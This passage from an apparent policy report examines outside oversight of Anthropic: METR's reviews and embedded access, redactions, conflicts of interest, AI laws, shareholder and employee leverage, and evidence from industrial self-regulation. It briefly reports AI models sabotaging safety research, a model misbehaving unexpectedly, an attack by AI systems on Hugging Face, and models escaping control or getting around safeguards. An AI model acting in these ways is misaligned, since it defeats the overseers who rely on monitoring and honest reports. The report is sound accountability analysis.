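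METR's agreement rests on the limited capabilities of the models Anthropic had in July, so it becomes less useful as models improve. Judging a more capable model safe would require knowing whether anyone had tested the safeguards. If METR had endorsed the safeguards, readers could have carried some of that confidence over to the next model.

The doubt about methods is more serious, because an assessment provides no information if it would come out as "low" whether the risk was low or high. The reviewers also pointed to an incident of a kind that the report had called unlikely, in which a model misbehaved seriously in particular circumstances, in a way that Anthropic had not known about. They thought it cast doubt on the whole argument that such incidents are rare.

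Reading the internal version changed the reviewers' minds on some points. It included real examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After seeing them, the reviewers thought that two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research were more likely, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version implied. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items, test the monitoring system end to end by having people attack it, and add to its list of dangers the possibility that AI could corrupt the company's internal decisions about safety.

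A published review is less credible if the company could have blocked it, because readers never see the reviews a company blocks. But this review was harsh, which suggests that Anthropic is willing to allow a lot of criticism to be published.

### The November assessment and its redactions

METR's work on automated research went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ran for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and how staff used AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units in which AI companies sell use of their models), which it used mostly to analyse data.

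METR published two documents on November 5. One estimates how fast Anthropic is improving its models, and the other uses that work to review the Risk Report's section on automated research.

The estimate starts from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR calculated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That amounts to about two years of earlier progress in one year. But other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

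METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

METR drew on this work in finding that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but may already have crossed the threshold for automated research. Agreement about the risk therefore hid a disagreement about whether the rules for more dangerous models should already have applied.

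Outsiders can't do much to settle that disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping its competitors speed up. This is a respectable reason, and also a safety reason for a company worried about the speed of AI, but it would apply to almost any good evidence about why research is speeding up.

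METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is far better than undisclosed redactions, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment, and METR itself says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity and not for METR, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists may have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should be able to read the evidence and reach their own conclusions. Cotra thought METR had come close to this in its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems, where a careful reader's interpretation would be "about as good as mine". Readers of the November assessment can't interpret the evidence as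 well as its evaluators can.

Cotra also doubts that "verification" is the right word for most of this work yet. She argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to confirm or disprove, so evaluators would do more good by producing new evidence. This is a fair point about claims about risk, but it applies less to claims about what companies do, many of which can be checked, such as whether a filter is running.

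### The terms of embedded access

Amodei promised in September that embedded evaluators would verify that Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. When it started working with METR in October, Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

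春夏冬 describes the terms under which six METR employees work inside Anthropic. They have desks there, company hardware, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. It withholds a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It withholds architecture because evaluators also work with competitors and might leak it by accident, and because it rarely matters to a risk assessment. Anthropic says it will share architectural details if they turn out to be highly relevant. The six work under an enforceable contract and can't share what they learn with the rest of METR.

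Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. In the first, Anthropic decides what evaluators see and must approve what they publish. In the second, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still demand the removal of certain kinds of information, but evaluators can say whether they think the removal was justified. METR is in the third tier, which has the same publication rights as the second and much more access. All the other evaluators are still at an early stage, with less access and fewer publication rights than METR.

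Even in the third tier, Anthropic has the final say on whether a piece of information belongs to a category it can remove. A company could interpret a category like "confidential intellectual property" very broadly, and readers would depend on METR to object.

The arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | Anthropic's power over publication | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
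| Compulsory review under RSP 3.0 | The Risk Report, nearly complete | Can keep confidential information out | No rule |
| Yearly procedural review | No terms set | No terms set | Anthropic commissions it |
| METR, October 20 | The internal Risk Report | Veto and unlimited redaction, neither used | METR takes no cash from AI companies |
| METR, November 5 | The private report, internal data and interviews | Could redact anything non-public, and cut most of the best evidence | No cash, but free tokens |
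| METR, embedded from October 15 | About what Anthropic's risk team sees | No veto; redaction within set categories | No cash; nonprofits may fund part of the work themselves |

The November documents are a poor test of the embedded terms. METR had begun that work a month before Amodei's promise, and only its last two weeks came after the October announcement. Anthropic also had a broader right to redact than it has now. METR's first report on how Anthropic's safeguards work in practice, and particularly what Anthropic removes from it, will be a better test.

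### Gyges's objection

The bluntest criticism of the plan, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), appeared within days of Amodei's essay. It argues that METR is not a meaningful check and gives four reasons.

The first, which Gyges considers the most serious, is social. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants, since an accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would have a conflict of interest.

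METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens worth a great deal. It also recently received $10 million from a programme at RAND, which got the money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR works inside Anthropic by invitation and has no legal powers, and its staff know that Anthropic can end their access.

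The objection about size is the easiest to answer, because auditors don't have to look at everything. If a safeguard is missing from 5% of a company's systems, an evaluator who checks 45 chosen at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one gap, whether the company has a thousand systems or a million. But a gap that affects one system in a thousand would take about 2,300 random checks to find with the same confidence. Six people can therefore discover that a company is generally careless, but they will probably miss a rare mistake unless they know where to look or can automate the search.

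An evaluator who uses Claude to read Anthropic's records depends on the company's product to find the company's faults, some of which may be faults in Claude. Evaluators could reduce this dependence by repeating part of the search with a competitor's model.

How much METR's social ties matter depends on how much it can publish. METR relies heavily on disclosure in its risk assessments, and its reviews state what it saw, what the company could redact, and whether the redactions mattered. This could work because, as Cotra argues, outside scientists who can see the evidence can tell a careful evaluator from an overly friendly one, so the evaluator's friendships matter less. Where a company redacts most of the evidence, readers must again rely on the evaluator's character, and Gyges's objection regains most of its force. The November assessment is therefore the hardest case for METR's defenders,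 even though METR was open about the redactions.

METR's record partly supports its credibility. It has reported that Anthropic miscounted a survey, that a central argument was inadequate, and that the company may have crossed a threshold without saying so. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to write this. But METR has also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk in all three reviews. Anthropic may have been right each time, but the record would look the same if METR were willing to criticise Anthropic's arguments but found it hard to tell friends that their models were too dangerous to use.

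A rule against personal ties between evaluators and Anthropic's staff would help. The RSP's rules for compulsory reviews already exclude people with family, romantic or household ties to staff. They don't mention past relationships or ordinary friendship, so they are looser than the standard Gyges has in mind. Anthropic's October definition of independence, as 春夏冬 quotes it, covers only shareholdings and financial or operational dependence. Anthropic could easily apply the RSP's stricter rules to embedded evaluators. Gyges also suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, which would be cheap.

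Gyges is right that METR's access is revocable. Anthropic itself stresses that it admits evaluators voluntarily, and no US law yet requires it to keep them. The best reply is that expelling METR would be embarrassing, since METR keeps the right to say what access it actually had. That protects more against an abrupt end to access than against a gradual decline, in which Anthropic employees stop mentioning things to evaluators and requests take longer to approve.

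Apollo Research's plan for its work at OpenAI shows why it may be worth accepting these weaknesses. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. Someone with access only to a finished model could begin to assess the second claim, but the others require access to training data, internal records and the monitoring system. A perfectly independent outsider can't assess those claims, so for now an imperfect evaluator is the only kind available.

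Apollo also negotiated terms that address some of the concerns Gyges raises. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, which gives the public a little evidence, and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

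### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence on how much independence matters. The state required plants with a high potential for pollution to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the rest with the old one.

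Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution. The true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

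These numbers show how little information an audit can provide. Out of 100 plants, 59 broke the limit and auditors reported 7. Even if all 7 reports were correct, 52 of the 93 plants with a clean report, or 56%, were breaking the limit. A clean report should therefore have lowered the estimated chance that a plant was in breach by only three percentage points, from 59% to 56%.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. With the same reduction, about 10 of the 52 plants above would have kept an undeserved clean report, and only about 20% of the plants with clean reports would have been over the limits. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the old system's problem was largely its incentives.

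Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved. This is direct evidence that better checking can lead to better practice, which the race to the top depends on. In this case, though, the regulator received the reports and could punish extreme violations.

Accenture's work for Anthropic is closest to the old system, because Anthropic both chose the firm and pays it. Anthropic accepts that this isn't ideal and has said that the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments, but that neither exists yet. METR is in between, since Anthropic chose it but doesn't pay it in cash. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement would come from removing payment alone.

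Gujarat's auditors also had an easier job. A second engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again, but two honest experts can read the same evidence and disagree about whether AI research has doubled in speed. Randomly assigning evaluators would also be hard, because so few groups have the expertise. Repeat measurements would be easier to copy, at least for questions about a company's practices. Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators with METR's level of access. One could recheck a random sample of another's findings on, say, which systems have their filters switched on, without Anthropic choosing the sample.

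## Who can act on a broken commitment

Unlike the regulator in Gujarat, METR can't punish anyone. It can publish what it finds at Anthropic, but it can't fine the company, sue it or stop a release. Its findings put pressure on Anthropic only if someone else can make a lapse hurt the company more than it helped. Regulators, shareholders, employees, customers and the public can all try, but their powers differ greatly.

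### State laws and the EU Code of Practice

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has made it illegal for a large AI developer to ignore its own published safety framework. PolicyRisk's summary of the law lists the main duties. The developer must write, publish and follow a framework, and review it every year. It can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or misstate how well it complies with its framework.

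New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic signed in 2025, sets out one way to do this, but the Act's requirements apply whether or not a developer signs.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
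| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| **Main duty** | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories of the Code do this through a framework they show to regulators |
| **Enforcer** | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

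California's fine is tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. At that rate, the largest fine for one violation equals about 67 minutes of cash flow. A court might count several violations, but even if a fine of a few million dollars were certain, it wouldn't outweigh the gain from releasing a major model a month early. The European fine might, since it could reach $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in annual turnover.

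SB 53 was stronger in an earlier draft. A California Legislature analysis lists amendments that cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Another amendment exempted false statements that a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Companies also no longer have to publish risk assessments for models they use internally. They send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and according to CalMatters, the state's public records law doesn't apply to those summaries.

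For about three months while SB 53 was in force, Anthropic's contractor platforms lacked the filters. If Anthropic promised those filters on all traffic in the framework it published under the law, the attorney general could seek a fine. The good-faith exemption would probably cover Anthropic's February statement that the risk was very low, since the company didn't know the filters were missing.

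In an early complaint under SB 53, the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its own framework. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model with "high" hacking ability, without the required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute shows a weakness in enforcing a policy that a company wrote itself, since the company can claim to know best what the text means. As far as the public record shows, California has not fined anyone under the law.

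People outside government may not learn much from the law's reporting system either. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the Office of Emergency Services must report on critical safety incidents every year starting in 2027, but in anonymized, aggregated form. A customer could learn that six incidents occurred and still not know which company to avoid.

### The White House Accord and Congress

The federal government has relied mostly on promises. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. In *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*, 李 writes that President Trump has called it morally binding. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal responded that the accord is industry-led self-regulation and can't replace legally binding rules.

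The accord now has deadlines. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors a month before the standards exist. Missing either deadline wouldn't be illegal, though it would break the company's promise to the president. The administration could still hurt the company in other ways, as it did when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

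The administration had considered a much stronger plan. According to the senators, the Office of the National Cyber Director's May draft would have required a 60-day government evaluation of frontier models, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users, and would have let the government block models that posed unacceptable risks. The senators cite press reports that executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, after which the administration narrowed the plan and made it voluntary. It later cut the testing window from 90 days to 30, reportedly after complaints from Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, and President Trump signed the resulting executive order in June.

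This is awkward for Anthropic because Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases, which is roughly what the May draft contained. The essay also welcomes that order as a small step. Anthropic may have objected to details of the draft rather than to mandatory rules in general. Warren and Blumenthal asked officials to hand over the companies' communications and the successive drafts by October 19, and these records would help outsiders determine what Anthropic objected to.

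Members of Congress also wrote to Anthropic. On October 27, Warren asked the company whether its safety controls were keeping up with its models and how going public would affect the risks, according to *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026). The same day, three senior House Democrats asked Anthropic and four other companies to list every known case of a model escaping control or getting around a safeguard. They also wanted to be told of future cases within 48 hours, or within 24 if critical infrastructure was involved.

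Neither letter had legal force, since the Democrats were in the minority and couldn't issue subpoenas. They then won both houses in the November elections. Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026) reports that Warren is expected to chair the Senate Banking Committee from January. Democrats could then demand answers to some of the same questions, and Anthropic couldn't easily refuse.

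### Shareholders

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, which exposed it to the most expensive legal penalty it faces for a misleading statement about safety. Under US securities law, people who bought the shares can sue over a material falsehood in the company's registration statement without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

The damages depend on the share price. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). If the discovery of a false safety claim pushed the price down to $70, investors could seek up to $13 a share, or about $12.7 billion in all. Anthropic would owe less if it could show that part of the fall had another cause. Investors can't recover anything under this rule while the price stays above $83, even if a safety claim was false.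 The shares closed their first day at $97.17.

The threat of such lawsuits may already have made Anthropic more candid. In November it corrected its prospectus to say that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, possibly because warning investors that something "may" happen can mislead them if it already has.

A long list of warnings also protects the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in a 335-page filing. One risk is that Anthropic's models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. If this happens, investors who had the warning will find it hard to argue that Anthropic misled them. People who own no shares can't use these rules. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that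 AI companies should have to write a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else.

Shareholders who dislike how Anthropic handles safety can't vote its leaders out. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for the share sale, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. On most other matters, a single share held by a company owned by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes. Mowshowitz reads the filing as also allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if enough employees vote with them.

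This structure could help safety, because ordinary shareholders are more likely to demand faster growth than longer testing. But it protects the founders equally well from shareholders who want more caution. Those shareholders' one other option is a lawsuit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Under Delaware law, investors with at least $2 million in shares can sue to enforce that duty. They would probably struggle to win, because courts give directors a lot of room to decide what balance is reasonable.

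Some public officials tried to use the share sale as leverage. Shortly before trading began, officials from Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico, several of whom help look after public employees' pensions, wrote to Amodei and the board. Eastmoney's report describes three demands:

- Anthropic should explain how it will manage the existential risks it warns about, including loss of control over its models.
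- It should set an end date for the founders' special powers and disclose more about how the Trust works.
- It should report publicly on how delaying a model would affect its revenue, cash flow, debt payments and profits.

The third demand is the most useful for checking the race to the top. An audited figure for a delay like that of Mythos would help outsiders tell whether the company had made a real sacrifice. The company would also find it harder to exaggerate how much it loses by being careful when it argues against a pause.

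Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reported that New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, had asked Anthropic in October to pause the sale until it dealt with concerns about governance and safety. His request also failed, and the sale went ahead on schedule, raising $81.3 billion.

Many pension funds hold index funds, which have to buy whatever stocks the index contains, so they can't always express disapproval by refusing to invest. Reuters' *Five U.S. state leaders want to delay Anthropic’s index entry* (2026) reports that financial officials from five Democratic-run states wrote to Nasdaq and FTSE Russell on December 7, asking them to wait before adding Anthropic to their indexes. The letters were about volatile prices, not safety. But a fund that must own the shares can't threaten to sell them over a broken safety promise, and with so few votes it can't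 do much else.

### Employees

Anthropic's employees know far more than its shareholders about whether it keeps its promises, and they are hard to replace. The company's filing lists the loss of key staff as a business risk.

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, described a surge of public attention in its newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said that he personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. The resignation was in the news by September 9, three days before Amodei promised to bring in embedded evaluators. It may have hastened that promise, but METR had been getting more access to Anthropic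 for months, so the timing is weak evidence that it did.

Coxon's public warning, as widely reported, was a judgment about the whole enterprise. It could embarrass Anthropic, but an attorney general can't prosecute a company for being generally irresponsible. A prosecution requires evidence that the company broke a particular rule, and departing employees usually can't take documents with them.

SB 53 offers some protection to current employees who report such evidence. Employers can't forbid them to tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a danger to public safety or a violation of the law, and ZwillGen notes that they can report anonymously. Employees can sue if the company retaliates, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. Anyone who uses the RSP's own anonymous channel instead is relying on the company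 to investigate itself.

SB 53's whistleblower protection has large gaps. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices that a filter is off might not qualify. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, so it would not have protected a contractor who reported the missing filters on Anthropic's platforms. It also doesn't protect leaks to journalists. Employees' reports are exempt from the public records law, so the public may never learn what they contained unless the attorney general acts.

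Leaks can still get results faster than official channels. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) describes how Axios reported in November on safety alarms inside frontier AI companies, and leading Democrats responded by demanding new restrictions. But an employee who leaks takes a serious personal risk. Many employees also own shares in the company, so they would lose money if a leak hurt its value.

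### Customers, the public and the MisAnthropic Statement

Customers could punish a broken promise by leaving, but there is little sign that they have. The Pentagon, the best-known customer to turn against Anthropic over its promises, wanted the company to drop them.

The most organized attempt to damage Anthropic's reputation came the day before its shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety arranged *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that it says could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving rules.

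The signers disagree about almost everything else in AI. They include Nate Soares, who runs an institute that expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns as "Beff Jezos" for developing AI as fast as possible. Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for his work on contracts, also signed, as did the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three Fields Medal winners in mathematics. Other signers include Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, and Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) puts the number of signers at about 430 by the evening of November 19, and the organizers counted more than 1,000 five days later.

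Some of the statement's charges are fairer than others. The first is largely fair. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The word "quietly" fits the promise that Anthropic dropped in version 2.1 of the RSP, but not the pause commitment, which it discussed with TIME. The charge about lobbying fits the leaked draft bill much better than Anthropic's support for SB 53. The conclusion depends on what "safe" means, since Anthropic's C+ was the best overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index.

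Amodei had answered very similar charges a month earlier in his reply to Nathan Calvin. In the text that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei also said that Anthropic's biological safeguards were strict because the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

If the statement was meant to deter investors, it had no visible effect, since the shares rose 17% on their first day. It may have had more influence on lawmakers or on people deciding whether to work at Anthropic, where the effects would be slower and harder to measure. But the statement is flawed as a penalty for broken promises because it doesn't say what Anthropic would have to do for the signers to withdraw their names. A company has little reason to change a practice if it expects the same condemnation either way. The officials' letter asked for three specific things, so Anthropic could satisfy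 the officials by doing them.

### Following a policy and meeting a minimum

If the law forced companies to keep their safety promises, outside critics might seem unnecessary. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require a company to follow its own policy, which is quite different from setting a minimum that every policy must meet. Suppose a company has promised to pause if its model crosses a certain threshold before the safeguards are ready, and the model then crosses it:

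| What the company does | If the law says "follow your policy" | If the law itself requires the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Legal | Legal |
| Releases the model anyway | Illegal | Illegal |
| Deletes the promise, then releases the model | Legal | Illegal |
| Had never made the promise | Legal | Illegal |

SB 53 lets a company change its framework without anyone's permission. If the change is material, the company has to publish the new version and a short reason within 30 days, so it could release a model before the public sees the change. If the RSP had been Anthropic's legal framework in February 2026, the company could still have removed the pause commitment as it did, and its published explanation would easily have met the requirement to give a reason.

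The legal duty to follow a policy is still worth having. It makes a secret breach illegal, and it forces a company that wants to lower its standard to do so in writing, where people can object. But somebody has to notice the new wording and care about it, so under this kind of law, critics who compare versions are the main defence against a policy that gets weaker each year.

A legal minimum would close the gap, but it is much harder to write. Amodei said Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew exactly what the risks would look like, and detailed rules might have missed the most important ones. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to go further, and compares frontier models to aircraft. He wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would speed up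 the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks, and a company couldn't escape the block by editing its own policy. How well this worked would depend heavily on details such as the standard of proof, which critics attacked in the leaked draft.

Outside critics would still be needed even with a good legal minimum. A regulator can demand records that critics will never see, but it may lack the staff to read them or face political pressure not to act. In California only the attorney general can bring a case for penalties, so if the attorney general does nothing, critics can do little more than complain. Critics also need to watch the regulator, which is difficult when the law keeps so many reports confidential. A race to the top means companies doing more than the law requires. A regulator can enforce those extra promises only if a company puts them in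 the framework the law requires, and Anthropic keeps many of its most ambitious ones in the RSP instead.

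## What happens when scrutiny relaxes

Nobody has measured whether AI companies become less careful when fewer people watch them. Researchers have studied the question in older industries by comparing how companies behaved when they were watched and when they weren't. Companies usually behaved somewhat worse when unwatched, and in some cases much worse when good behaviour mattered most.

### Responsible Care and its auditors

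In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Its main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and over 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members set their own targets, assessed their own progress and reported it to the association, which didn't require outside checks.

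King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether self-regulation worked in the chemical industry. They used the toxic emissions reports that US plants have to file with the government, covering 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what a plant of its size and type would normally emit.

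Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to the programme. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, but this result is less certain because it stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That stricter method relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were more confident that membership had not made companies improve faster.

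The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but non-members cut theirs faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. They also warn that a shared standard can act as a "smoke screen", since it makes good and bad companies look alike to anyone who can't measure what they do. The twelve published AI safety frameworks, with their similar thresholds and vocabulary, could have the same effect.

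Later work on the programme's early years found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants but that membership reduced accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that members' plants produced 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution. Average pollution was falling by 4% a year, so members were roughly three and a half years behind. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same researchers, estimated that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%. A second method gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100.

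One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while slow emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, a voluntary programme may work best on the dangers that a company already has reasons to avoid.

The association made outside certification compulsory in 2005. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a government report partly credited King and Lenox's research with improving the programme. But Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136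 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

In an early draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain that auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but the standard didn't set a level of emissions. They also note that government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, which left certification less to add. They cite two careful studies of a similar international standard in which certified plants cut their pollution more than others. Audits of management systems can help, then, but they don't replace measuring the outcome people care about, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

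The yearly review under Anthropic's RSP covers procedures and not outcomes, so it looks more like Responsible Care certification than the Gujarat audits. The same may be true of the auditors that six companies have promised the White House, because the minimum standards due in January are for internal controls.

Responsible Care did succeed in limiting the harm that an accident at one chemical company did to others. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that this harm increased after a major crisis in the industry, then shrank once the industry had its new programme. Together with the emissions studies, this suggests that a voluntary scheme can protect an industry's reputation without making its members cleaner.

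### Which companies keep a promise to police themselves

Some companies do keep their promises. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when a commitment to self-policing led to real changes at US industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003.

Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through. Companies chose whether to make the commitment, so it's hard to be certain about cause and effect, but Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

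Anthropic appears to meet one of these conditions, because no law required it to publish the RSP. It does less well on the other, because no regulator inspects frontier AI companies as closely as the government inspects a large factory. The finding about poor compliers also counts against the last premise of the race to the top, that rivals will match the leader's practice, because the companies that most need to change are the least likely to keep the commitments they sign.

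### Air pollution on the days nobody measures it

US counties that exceed the limits on fine particles in the air face expensive restrictions. Measuring the particles every day costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for measuring every sixth day, so the government lets many sites use the cheaper schedule. It also publishes the monitoring dates in advance.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite readings to compare the air on measuring days and other days around sites that measured pollution once every six days. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on measuring days, about the difference between a weekday and a weekend. The gap did not appear around sites that measured every day, and it disappeared when a monitor on the six-day schedule closed.

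The gap was over 7% when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, but almost zero when its air had been good. Local governments may have helped to create the gap. In a sample of 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely on measuring days than on other days to issue an air-quality warning, which asks people to pollute less.

A gap of 7% can change whether a county meets the limit. If the gap lasted all year in a county whose true average was 15.8 micrograms per cubic metre, when the limit was 15, the monitor would record about 14.9 and the county would pass.

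The satellite Zou used measured the whole column of air above a site once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning. It couldn't show which factory had cut back. The pattern is still hard to explain without the monitoring schedule, because very little else repeats every six days.

### What local newspapers were preventing

Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2021), in *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town*, studied local newspapers, the kind of watcher that most resembles AI's outside critics. They used records of 26,450 violations of federal rules, on matters from workplace safety to fraud, at 10,647 sites owned by large US companies between 2000 and 2017. They compared the change in violations at sites where a local newspaper had closed with the change elsewhere over the same period.

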